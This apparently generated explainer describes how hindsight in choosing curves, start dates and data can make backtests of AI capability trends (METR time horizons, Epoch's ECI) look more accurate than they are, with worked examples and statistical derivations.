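# Hindsight in backtests of AI trend forecasts

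## What is a backtest of an AI trend?

A backtest is a test of a forecasting method on events that have already happened. The tester hides the later part of a data series, fits a curve to the earlier part, uses the curve to forecast the hidden part, and measures how far off the forecasts were. Traders test investment rules this way, and economists test methods for forecasting growth or inflation. Researchers who track AI progress now do it too, and they cite a small error as a reason to trust a curve's forecasts for future dates.

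The full name is pseudo-out-of-sample backtest. "Out-of-sample" means that the forecast is scored on data that weren't used to fit it. "Pseudo" means that the outcomes had already happened when the tester began work. The tester may have seen them and chosen the curve, the starting year or the measure of AI ability accordingly. If so, a low error is partly due to the tester's knowledge of the outcomes.

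The method being tested is usually trend extrapolation. The forecaster plots some measure of AI ability over time, fits a line to the points, and extends it to predict the value at a later date. The forecaster uses no information about chips, money or research ideas, and assumes that whatever produced the past pattern will continue to produce it.

Two data series come up often in this work. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, publishes the time horizon. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the field, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both are statistical estimates rather than direct measurements.

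### The time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person anything from a second to 30 hours. They timed people on most of the tasks and estimated the rest. Then they ran each AI model about eight times on every task and fitted a curve for its chance of success:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

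Here t is the time the task takes a skilled person, while h and β are numbers estimated separately for each AI model. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. So h is the model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which AI models succeed 80% of the time is between a sixth and a quarter of h. A model with a one-hour time horizon therefore succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 10 to 15 minutes.

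METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new values, describes the time horizon as a measure of a task's difficulty. It is not the length of time an AI system can work alone, though people often take it for that. According to the page, when AI agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people do.

The trend comes from a second, separate fit, a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons:

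log₂ h = a + b × (release date)

A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth. When dates are measured in days, 1/b is the number of days the horizon takes to double. Kwa and colleagues estimated this doubling time at 207 days for AI models released between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

Release dates enter only in this second step. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) stress that the exponential pattern is an empirical finding and is not built into the way METR estimates each horizon. They also found that, for AI models, difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on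 the chart.

METR has since changed the tasks. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced TH1.1, a revision of the original suite (TH1) with 228 tasks, and gave new estimates for 14 AI models. By May 2026 the best AI models were so close to the top of that suite that METR warned on its page against relying on values above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), in November. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

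### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An AI benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks with a score. Any single benchmark is useful for only a short period, because early AI models all score near zero on it and later ones all score near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale, much as examiners compare students who sat different exams. If enough AI models have taken both an easy benchmark and a harder one, their scores show how much harder the second is. This makes it possible to compare AI models that never took the same benchmark.

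The formula is close kin to METR's:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the capability of the AI model, D the difficulty of the benchmark and α the benchmark's slope. An AI model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the index. An AI model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML, whose slope is 0.08, and 72% on ARC-AGI, whose slope is 0.21. The steeper benchmark distinguishes AI models well only when their capability is near its difficulty.

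Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. The first version used least squares on 1,324 scores from 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks. The current version uses a Bayesian fit, which gives each AI model's capability a range as well as a single value. In both versions, the benchmark scores aren't enough to determine the scale. For example, adding ten to every C and every D leaves the expected scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other value is relative to those.

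ECI scores have no natural zero and no unit that a layman would recognise, because the index combines so many benchmarks. As a rough guide, Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. Trend-fitters use ECI scores without taking logarithms. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards.

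### A backtest, step by step

The arithmetic is simple enough to do on a handful of points. METR's January 2026 table of TH1.1 values includes these five AI models, listed here with their release dates:

- GPT-4, 14 March 2023: 3.5 minutes
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025: 60 minutes
- o3, 16 April 2025: 121 minutes
- GPT-5, 7 August 2025: 214 minutes
- Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025: 320 minutes

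(METR corrected a fitting mistake in March 2026, so its current values differ somewhat.)

1. **Choose a forecast origin**, the date at which the tester pretends to stand. Take the day of o3's release. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 then lie in the future, and their values are the held-out data.
2. **Fit the curve** to what remains. A least-squares line through the logarithms of the first three horizons gives a doubling time of 159 days.
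3. **Forecast.** Extended to GPT-5's release date, the line reaches 157 minutes.
4. **Score the forecast.** METR's value is 214 minutes, and 214/157 is 1.36, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.36.
5. **Move the origin forward** and repeat. With GPT-5 added to the fit, the doubling time becomes 153 days and the forecast for Claude Opus 4.5 is 294 minutes. The error is 320/294, or 1.09.
6. **Average the errors.** The geometric mean of 1.36 and 1.09 is 1.22, so the next-step forecasts missed by about 22% on average.

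It makes sense to measure the error as a ratio because the trend line is fitted to logarithms. An error of a factor of two then counts the same at ten minutes as at ten hours. Hyndman's *tsCV*, the manual page for a standard piece of forecasting software, defines the error as the outcome minus the forecast. On a logarithmic scale, that difference is the logarithm of the ratio of the outcome to the forecast.

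His notation also labels each error by how far ahead the forecast reached, since a method can do well on the next observation and badly a year out. From the April origin one can forecast Claude Opus 4.5 too, two releases ahead:

| Forecast origin | AI models in the fit | Forecast for | Forecast (min) | METR's value (min) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 | GPT-5 | 157 | 214 | 1.36 |
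| April 2025 | GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 253 | 320 | 1.27 |
| August 2025 | the same three and GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 294 | 320 | 1.09 |

Whether a 22% error is good depends on how well a simpler forecast would have done. A forecast that each new AI model would equal the last would have missed by factors of 1.77 and 1.50, or 1.63 on average. A simple forecast that others have to beat is called a reference forecast, and an error figure published without one is hard to interpret.

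Forecasters move the origin because, with only one, an outlier or a sudden shift in level can make a poor method beat a better one by accident, as Svetunkov explains in *Rolling Origin* (2025). A moving origin also suits short series. According to SAS's *Rob Hyndman on time series cross validation* (2016), forecasters usually prefer to set aside the latest 20% of the history for scoring, and use a moving origin when they have too little data for that. AI trends are very short series. When TH1.1 came out, it covered only 11 AI models that had been state of the art at release, meaning that each scored higher than every earlier model when it appeared.

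As the origin advances, the tester has to decide whether to keep the oldest data. An expanding window keeps everything, as in the table. A rolling window has a fixed length and drops the oldest observation as it adds each new one. (Both can be used in a "rolling origin" test, which only means that the origin moves.) More data makes the estimate more stable, but *Model validation*, a statistics guide, warns that old observations may come from before a break in the trend. The choice of window can change the forecast a great deal. With a rolling window of three AI models, GPT-4 would drop out at the August origin, the doubling time would shrink to 95 days, and the forecast for Claude Opus 4.5 would rise from 294 minutes to 504, which is nearly 1.6 times METR's value.

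The expanding window's apparent clear win is weak evidence in its favor, because both forecasts fall well inside METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5, which runs from 170 to 729 minutes. According to a later METR note, the intervals have usually spanned about a factor of two in each direction. They have since widened, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) reports one of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The errors tend to shift all the horizons up or down together, so the slope is more certain than any single point. Still, a backtest scores forecasts against estimates, so some of what it counts as forecasting error is measurement error.

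Published backtests follow the same steps with more data and more care. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares several curves on four series, including the ECI and the TH1.1 time horizon. It uses an expanding window that starts with at least four or five observations and grows by one each time. At every origin, it computes the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared miss) for the next observation and for all observations within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. The researchers chose the six-month error as their main measure beforehand, to balance the need for a real forecasting distance against the small amount of data.

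These decisions make up the specification, which is everything the tester fixes before estimating any parameters. It covers the shape of the curve, the start date, the data to include, the rule for outliers and the measure of error. In the small example, the specification was a straight line in logarithms, starting in March 2023 and fitted to hand-picked AI models, with errors measured as ratios. A person who could already see all five horizons made these choices before the fitting procedure ran.

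### Three grades of test

The example also used TH1.1 values, which did not exist in August 2025, so nobody could have fitted that line then. METR's figure for GPT-5 at the time was about 138 minutes, not 214. Tests of a forecasting method come in three grades, according to how much later information they use.

The **backtest on today's data** is the weakest kind. The tester leaves the later observations out of the fit, but uses the current, revised values of the earlier ones and can choose any method known today.

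A **real-time evaluation** restricts each forecast to the data and methods available at its origin. The data must be the vintage of that date, meaning the series as it then stood. The forecast therefore can't benefit from later revisions or from techniques developed later. Hindsight can still affect the results, because the tester works after the event and can choose an available method that happened to do well.

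A **prospective test** scores a forecast that was published, with its specification fixed, before the outcome was known. This prevents anyone from fitting the specification to the outcome, deliberately or unknowingly. The drawback is having to wait for the outcome. Kwa and colleagues' extrapolation has AI models reaching a time horizon of one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031, so it can't be fully scored for years. A backtest takes an afternoon, which largely explains why backtests are much more common.

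## How can hindsight enter a test whose held-out data were never fitted?

A backtest fits a model without the later data, but the person who chooses the model's specification can usually see those data. Knowledge of the outcome can therefore influence that choice and, through it, the test result.

The observations are y₁ through y_T, where y_T is the latest. The forecast origin, t, is a point before T.

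| | Data behind the choice of specification | Data behind the parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Honest forecast | y₁ to y_t | y₁ to y_t |
| Contaminated forecast | y₁ to y_T | y₁ to y_t |

A hindsight specification is one that somebody chose after seeing data from later than the forecast origin. The same specification can therefore be hindsight for one origin and not for another. For example, if a forecaster settles on a straight line in January 2026, it is a fair choice for forecasting that March but a hindsight specification in a backtest whose origin is August 2025.

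The fault is hard to spot because the parameters in both rows are fitted only to data up to t, and an audit of the code will confirm this.

In the small backtest of five AI models, the expanding window at the August 2025 origin missed METR's value for Claude Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.09, and the rolling window of three AI models missed it by a factor of 1.58. A tester who knows that value can pick the expanding window and report the smaller miss. A tester in August 2025 could not have compared the windows' past accuracy, because at the only earlier origin both contained the same three AI models and gave the same forecast. Choosing at random would have given a typical miss of a factor of 1.31, the geometric mean of the two. Hindsight therefore cuts the reported error from 31% to 9%, even though neither fit uses data from after August.

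Clark and McCracken (2010), in *Testing for Unconditional Predictive Ability*, set out the assumption that a contaminated backtest breaks. The forecaster wants to know the expected squared error of the next forecast, E(y_T+1 − ŷ_T+1)², where ŷ is the forecast and y the outcome. Nobody can compute this, since the outcome lies in the future. The tester instead makes forecasts at P past origins and averages their squared errors:

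(1/P) × Σ (y_t+1 − ŷ_t+1)²

The average past error is informative if the tester uses the same method at each past origin as at T. At T, the forecaster has to choose a specification without having seen the next observation. A tester who chooses the specification in hindsight has already seen the observation that followed each past origin, so the past errors come from an easier task than forecasting from T.

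Hindsight does no harm if the forecaster would have chosen the same specification at t without it, because the two rows of the table then lead to the same forecast. But an outsider can rarely check what the forecaster would have chosen, and the forecaster may not know either.

### How the outcome reaches the specification

The most straightforward way is through an **open search**, in which the tester runs the backtest with many specifications and reports the one with the smallest error. The number of specifications grows quickly. Four curve shapes, three start dates, two outlier rules and two error measures already make 48. An open search is at least easy to correct for if the tester reports every specification they tried.

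Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that a researcher who runs a single analysis can still have the same problem as one who tries many and reports the best. They write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for all the analyst's decisions, such as which cases to exclude. If the analyst fixed φ in advance, the usual statistics apply. With **forking paths**, φ depends on the data, so the test becomes T(y; φ(y)). The analyst runs one test, but would have run a different one if the data had come out differently.

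Gelman and Loken take their examples from psychology. In 2013 Beall and Tracy reported that women were more likely to wear red or pink at peak fertility, which they defined as days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle. In the same year and journal, Durante and colleagues linked the cycle to voting intentions. They compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. Both teams found statistically significant effects, and both could defend their choice of days. Gelman and Loken point out that if red shirts had been common in the first days of the cycle, Beall and Tracy could have adopted the other team's comparison and felt they were simply following the literature. Each decision seems to follow naturally from the theory to a researcher who sees only one dataset.

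The same thing can easily happen with an AI trend. A forecaster plots the data, notices that the recent points rise faster, and starts the fit where the rise begins. The forecaster runs only one fit and gets one error figure. If the recent points had stayed on the old line, the forecaster would have kept the old start date and thought that choice equally obvious.

It is hard to prove what someone would have done. Gelman and Loken give some reasons to doubt researchers who say their choices didn't depend on the data. If the researchers had a plan beforehand, they could have registered it. And if teams working on similar questions make different choices, those choices were less inevitable than they seemed. Such comparisons are easy to make for AI forecasts because several groups fit curves to the same few series.

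The third way is through an **inherited choice**, where the tester takes the standard specification from earlier work. That specification may have become standard because it fitted the data that the tester now holds out. Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, note that this can happen without any single researcher searching, if several independently try different predictors and only the successful results are published.

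Hindsight can enter through the choice of curve. Someone backtesting METR's time horizon in 2026 might fit a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons because everyone uses one. If horizons had levelled off in 2025, everyone, including the tester, would probably be using a curve that flattens. Kwa and colleagues published their straight line in March 2025, so they could not have fitted it to AI models released after that. The publication date doesn't rule out hindsight for models released earlier. Even for later models, a tester who picks that line in 2026 over rival forecasts from 2025 may be picking it because it did well.

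All three are forms of data snooping. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, considers the problem practically unavoidable with time series because there is usually only one history to study. A psychologist who doubts a result can recruit new participants, but a forecaster can't rerun 2019 to 2026 to see whether the same curve would perform best again.

### How much luck is worth

We can calculate the gain from choosing the luckiest of n specifications. Suppose that higher scores are better and that all n specifications are equally good, meaning they would have the same average score over many possible histories. In the one history that happened, each score differs from this average by luck. Assume that this luck, measured in standard deviations, is independent across specifications and normally distributed.

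The best score is below some value x only if all n scores are. Each is below x with probability Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so all of them are with probability Φ(x)ⁿ. Differentiating gives the probability density of the best score, n Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x), where φ is now the normal density. The expected best score is the average of x under that density:

m(n) = ∫ x · n Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

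This is a special case of the formula in Cook's (2022) *Order statistics for normal distributions*. For n = 8, the integral is about 1.42, so the best of eight equally good specifications is expected to score about 1.42 standard deviations above their true average by luck alone.

Independence is unrealistic, though. All the curves face the same outcomes, so an AI model that is surprisingly strong makes most of them miss in the same direction. To allow for this, split the luck of specification i into a part C that all of them share and a part Eᵢ of its own:

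luckᵢ = √ρ · C + √(1 − ρ) · Eᵢ

C and the Eᵢ are independent, each with mean zero and standard deviation one. Each specification's luck still has a standard deviation of one, and any two specifications have correlation ρ. C is the same for all of them, so it doesn't affect which one wins, and its average is zero. The winner's average advantage therefore comes only from the Eᵢ and is √(1 − ρ) · m(n). With ρ = 0.9, the square root is 0.316, and the average advantage of the best of eight falls from 1.42 to 0.45.

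In the table, the advantage grows slowly with the number of specifications. Most of the values for independent scores are half those that Cook (2026) lists in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, because the expected distance from the lowest score to the highest is twice the expected maximum.

| Specifications tried | Expected gain, independent | Expected gain, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
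| 2 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.49 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.79 |

A tester who tries 100 specifications gains less than twice as much as one who tries eight, the number of curves Epoch AI's backtest compares. The similarity of the specifications matters more than their number.

The size of a standard deviation depends on the number of forecasts. For N independent, normally distributed errors, the standard deviation of the root mean square error is roughly 1/√(2N) times its true value. With ten forecasts, that is 22%. The reported error of the best of eight curves would then be about 32% too low if the curves' scores were independent, or 10% too low if their correlation were 0.9. A true typical miss of 30% would appear as about 20% or 27%, respectively. With a hundred forecasts, the reported error would be about 10% or 3% too low.

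AI backtests contain closer to ten forecasts than a hundred, and overlapping forecasts provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones, so a curve can more easily score well by luck. But similar curves fitted to the same points probably have highly correlated errors, which limits how much a tester can gain by luck from trying several. The errors are likely to be less correlated when the tester chooses which AI models or benchmarks to include, because this changes the outcomes as well as the forecasts. Choices about data may therefore leave more room for luck than choices about curves.

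The calculation assumes that the specifications are equally good. If one is better, a search will tend to find it, and part of its lead will be real. With one short history, it is difficult to tell how much.

The same calculation applies to forking paths, with n as the number of specifications the analyst might have chosen after seeing other data, but nobody has recorded that number. The full gain is an upper limit here, because someone who picks a curve by looking at a chart won't always pick the one with the smallest error.

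Trying several specifications also makes a false positive more likely in significance tests. Suppose a tester checks whether each of eight specifications beats the reference forecast, using a test with a 5% false-positive rate. If none is better than the reference and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. If the test statistics are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, the chance is about 11%, still about twice the nominal rate. White's reality check is one way to correct for testing many specifications.

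### Why holding data out is not enough

This calculation is the same whether the scores come from fitted or held-out data. Inoue and Kilian make the same point about economic forecasting, where many researchers trusted out-of-sample tests because they seemed to guard against a search for lucky results.

Inoue and Kilian consider the usual test with a moving origin and an expanding window. Once it is finished, the researcher knows how well the regression did out of sample and is "free to experiment with alternative predictors prior to publication". The held-out data therefore protect against a search over predictors only the first time anyone looks at the result.

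Inoue and Kilian also argue that holding data out often reduces a test's power, its chance of detecting a relationship that really exists, because splitting the sample loses information. If the thresholds for significance account for the search, tests on the full history are as reliable as out-of-sample tests and tend to have more power. In their simulations, a one-sided test on the full history beat every out-of-sample test they tried, but with a two-sided test and a search over two predictors, the moving-origin tests sometimes did better. In the version published in 2005, Inoue and Kilian conclude that data mining, their name for such searches, isn't a plausible explanation for why full-history tests find predictability more often than out-of-sample tests do.

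Diebold (2015) makes a related complaint in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*. He helped devise the Diebold-Mariano test to compare forecasts, but economists went on to use it in pseudo-out-of-sample tests to decide which of several equations best describes the economy. Diebold thinks there are simpler and more convincing ways to do that using the full sample.

The results about power may not carry over to AI trends. Inoue and Kilian derive them for very long series of stationary data (data whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time). They also ask whether a predictor has any value at all, while an AI forecaster wants to know how large the next error will be. The argument about searching, however, requires only that researchers can look at the result and try again.

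### How large the gap has been elsewhere

To measure the effect directly, one needs to take a method that somebody chose using old data and test it on new data. Finance has many such methods and plenty of new data. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 characteristics of companies or their shares, such as size or recent returns, that 80 published studies had linked to later stock returns. For each characteristic, they formed a portfolio that buys the fifth of stocks with the best predicted returns and sells short the fifth with the worst.

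These portfolios earned an average of 0.582% a month over the periods that the original studies covered. Compared with that figure, average monthly returns were 0.150 percentage points (26%) lower between the end of a study's data and its publication, and 0.337 points (58%) lower after publication.

McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% fall as an upper limit on the effect of data mining and other statistical biases, because some investors probably learned of a predictor before publication, for example from a working paper, and their trading would also have reduced the profits. They attribute the further fall of 32 points to investors who acted on the published research. AI progress has no obvious counterpart to this trading, so the 26% is the more useful comparison.

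The estimate isn't very stable. A draft by McLean and Pontiff (2013) covered 82 characteristics and attributed a fall of only about 10% to statistical bias, a fall they couldn't distinguish from zero. The estimate also isn't specific to backtests, because it measures the fall from the return over each study's whole sample. Those samples averaged 323 months, which left less room for luck than a dozen AI models do, and for that reason alone the gap for AI trends could well be larger.

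Evidence from image recognition suggests the opposite. Researchers had spent nearly ten years tuning image classifiers and comparing them on the same two sets of test images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so data snooping seemed likely. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran old and recent classifiers on them.

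Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But a fall could have several causes, and Recht and colleagues split it into three parts. Write L for the error rate, S and S′ for the old and new test sets, and D and D′ for the wider populations of images from which they come:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The first bracket is the effect of adapting classifiers to the old test images, which corresponds to hindsight in a backtest. The second is the difference in difficulty between the two populations. The last is random variation from sampling the new images, which is too small with 10,000 images to explain the drop in accuracy on ImageNet.

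The newest classifiers lost the least accuracy on the new images, although researchers had had the longest time to tune them to the old ones. If adaptation were the main cause of the drop, these classifiers should have lost the most. On CIFAR-10, the best classifier fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an early one fell from 88.5% to 77.5%. Each point of accuracy gained on the old images corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new ones for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, and the ranking of classifiers hardly changed. An earlier replication, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), had also found no sign of overfitting to the test images.

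The more likely cause was that the new images were slightly harder. When Recht and colleagues built another ImageNet test set from the images that human labellers most consistently matched to their category, average accuracy was 2.1 points above the original figure instead of 11.8 below it. They couldn't rule out that adaptation had caused about the same drop in every classifier's accuracy, because an equal drop would leave their ranking unchanged.

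The best-of-n calculation helps explain why so much reuse did so little damage. On 10,000 images, the measured accuracy of a classifier that is right 80% of the time has a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The best of 100 equally good classifiers would look only 1 point better than it is, or 0.3 points better if their results had a correlation of 0.9. High correlation is plausible here because Recht and colleagues noticed that many classifiers make the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) proposes this similarity as a reason for the lack of overfitting.

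Curves fitted to an AI trend may be just as similar to one another, but the tester scores them on a handful of releases rather than 10,000 images, so the image results are only weak reassurance. Recht and colleagues could also separate overfitting from a change in difficulty because they had dozens of classifiers to compare. When a published AI trend line starts to miss, hindsight may have made it look more accurate than it was, or the trend may have changed, and we can't tell which from the misses alone.

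### Should forecasters ignore what they know?

If growth has clearly sped up, a forecast for next year should take that into account, and a curve that someone chose after seeing the change will often be better than one chosen before. At the latest origin, this choice is honest by the definition above because nobody has seen next year's data.

Hindsight does make the backtest underestimate how wrong that forecast is likely to be. In the window example, a forecaster in December 2025 could reasonably prefer the expanding window because it had just done better, though the evidence was thin. But it was unreasonable to expect a miss of 9% the next time, because that figure leaves out the risk of choosing the wrong window, which the forecaster still faces with every new forecast. Likewise, a curve with a bend in the right place has small errors around that bend, but whoever uses it won't know in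 advance when the next bend is coming.

Hindsight lowers the backtest error whether the forecaster learned a lasting feature of the trend from the later data or only noise. The forecast itself improves only in the first case, and in the second it may get worse.

As a result, people trust the forecast too much. In the example above, a search over eight independent specifications made a true miss of 30% look like about 20%. If a forecaster used the smaller figure to draw a 95% prediction interval, the interval would contain the outcome only about 80% of the time. If the specifications had a correlation of 0.9, it would contain the outcome about 92% of the time.

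Gelman and Loken discuss a similar defence. A researcher might admit that other data would have led to another analysis, but say that papers should report what was found. They have some sympathy with this, but reply that the p-value then no longer has its stated meaning, because it depends on what the researcher would have done with other data. They add that the findings may still be true. Likewise, the curve in a contaminated backtest may be right, but the small error is weaker evidence for the curve than it seems.

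A forecaster can get a fairer error estimate by making the choice of specification part of the test. To do this, the forecaster writes the choice down as a rule, such as "use whichever of these eight curves has had the smallest average error so far", and reapplies it at every forecast origin with only the data up to that point. The resulting error covers the whole procedure, including the times the rule selects a curve that then does badly. The forecaster can still use hindsight to forecast next year, by choosing the curve that looks best today.

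Rerunning the rule at each origin removes only the hindsight that the rule covers. Somebody still has to choose the list of eight curves, and a curve may be on it only because of what happened in 2024. The early origins also offer very few past errors on which to base a choice. If the specification came from a person's judgement rather than a rule, the choice can't be rerun, because nobody can look at the data of August 2025 and forget what came next.

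## What happens when the shape of the curve is chosen with hindsight?

One of the eight curves in Epoch AI's backtest was included because of what happened in 2024. It consists of two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other AI models. Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The first ones, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out on 12 September 2024, and before then nobody outside OpenAI had much reason to propose separate lines. This curve did best on three of the four series in Epoch AI's April 2026 study, but some of the study's forecast origins are before that date.

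### Eight curves on four series

Two of the four series are the ECI and METR's time horizon, and Epoch AI built the other two. Its combined maths index puts results from several mathematics benchmarks on one scale, using the same kind of formula as the ECI but applying it to each question. Its WeirdML V2 index covers coding tasks in which an AI model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools.

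In the formulas below, y is the score (for METR's series, the logarithm of the time horizon) and t is the number of years since the first observation. The other letters are parameters, which Epoch AI estimates by least squares.

| Curve | Formula |
|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt |
| Reasoning split | separate straight lines for reasoning and other AI models |
| Piecewise line | one straight line, or two with a break between them |
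| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t), c ≥ 0 |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct², c ≥ 0 |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, p > 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct), c > 0 |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) |

The table lists the curves from the slowest implied growth to the fastest, and the hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at t = t₀. None of the eight levels off, unlike the S-shaped curves that some researchers have fitted to METR's data. The limits on c and p also stop the smooth curves from slowing down. Leaving out curves that slow down makes sense in a study that asks whether progress has sped up. But a forecaster listing candidates in 2023 might well have included a curve that flattens, and would then have risked choosing it.

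Because Epoch AI had settled on the six-month error beforehand, it couldn't pick the distance that favoured a particular curve. As a further precaution, it prepared each series in four ways:

- only AI models that were state of the art at release
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- the best score available on each day
- a daily series interpolated between record-setting AI models, so that a burst of releases doesn't look like faster progress

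The broad conclusions were the same for all four.

Epoch AI also checked how much its ranking of the curves depended on individual observations. It dropped one observation at a time (or, for the daily series, blocks of 10% of the data) and ranked the curves again. The original winner was the curve with the lowest average six-month error, and any curve that beat it in at least 5% of the reruns joined a set of "best-performing" curves. With 20 observations or fewer, beating it in one rerun is enough. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal test. It can show that a ranking depends on one unusual release, but it can't detect hindsight in the choice of curves, because every rerun compares the same ones.

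Separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump in performance and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves also did well on individual series, so Epoch AI doesn't commit to a precise growth rate. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line for all AI models did best.

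### Forecasting reasoning models before they existed

The first training window for the time horizon ends in January 2024, and the first for the ECI ends in June 2024. Neither window contains a reasoning model, so there is no data for fitting the second line. Even in late September 2024, the only reasoning models shared one release date, so it was still impossible to fit a slope, which takes at least two dates.

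Epoch AI doesn't explain how it estimated the second line at these origins and doesn't appear to have published the code. It may have used a single line until it had enough reasoning models. In that case, the split and the straight line would give identical forecasts at the early origins, and neither would gain from hindsight there. If it skipped these origins for the split alone, the split's average error would leave out some of the hardest forecasts. Fitting the second line with later data would leak future information into the forecasts, but that would contradict Epoch AI's description of its procedure.

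A rough reconstruction shows how much the choice of curve matters. In September 2026 Epoch AI published a follow-up with its ECI values, in which the reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the non-reasoning line by 6. The table below uses those values for AI models that were state of the art at release, starting with GPT-4. For each forecast origin, it gives the root mean square error, in ECI points, for the record-setting AI models of the next six months, all of which were reasoning models. The figures illustrate the problem but don't reproduce the study, which used an earlier vintage of the ECI and also included GPT-3.5.

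| Forecast origin | Latest AI model in the fit | One straight line | Reasoning line | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.5 | can't be fitted | 10.1 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 9.5 | can't be fitted | 6.0 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 6.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0 | 0.8 | 3.8 |

The straight line's average error is 7.9 points over all four origins but 5.8 over the last two, so any curve that skips the first two rows has an advantage. A leak could have a larger effect. The reasoning line in the September follow-up misses o1-mini and o1 by only 1.3 points on average. Epoch AI fitted it to releases up to June 2026, so no forecaster could have drawn it in June 2024.

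In December 2024 a forecaster could have proposed the split, but had only o1-mini and o1 to fit it to. The line through them rises by 23 points a year and overshot the next three record-setters. It was still more accurate than the single straight line, but less accurate than the reference forecast that nothing would change. Epoch AI's list has no such reference forecast. By the end of March 2025, with one more reasoning model, the slope had fallen to 14.5 points a year and the forecasts were excellent. This suggests the split described something real and wasn't merely a product of hindsight.

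The forecaster also had to guess which line the next leading AI model would belong to. This wasn't certain in late 2024, and OpenAI released another large non-reasoning model, GPT-4.5, in February 2025. The follow-up sorts AI models by a simple rule that relies on hindsight. It counts everything up to GPT-4.5 as non-reasoning, apart from seven named exceptions, and everything after it as reasoning. Using labels like these to score the split on held-out AI models gives it information that the other seven curves don't need.

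WeirdML V2 is the only series whose first training window, ending in January 2025, closes after both o1-preview and o1 had come out, and the only one on which the split did not win. This result would be expected if hindsight had helped the split on the other series, but one series can't establish that it did. Epoch AI offers two other explanations: developers haven't aimed their training at tasks with so few attempts and no tools, and with only about a year of data from before reasoning models, a real change would be hard to detect.

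Two later AI models provide a cleaner test, because they came out after Epoch AI had published the split. The reasoning line, fitted to the September values up to GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026), is 2.3 points too low for GPT-5.5 Pro and 1.4 too low for Claude Fable 5. A single straight line through all the record-setters since GPT-4 is 3.2 and 2.3 points too low. The split is again more accurate, but only by 0.9 points for each model. Reasoning models now make up most of the record-setters, so they largely determine the single line too, and its slope of 13.2 points a year is almost the same as the reasoning line's 13.5.

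### Is a causal reason enough?

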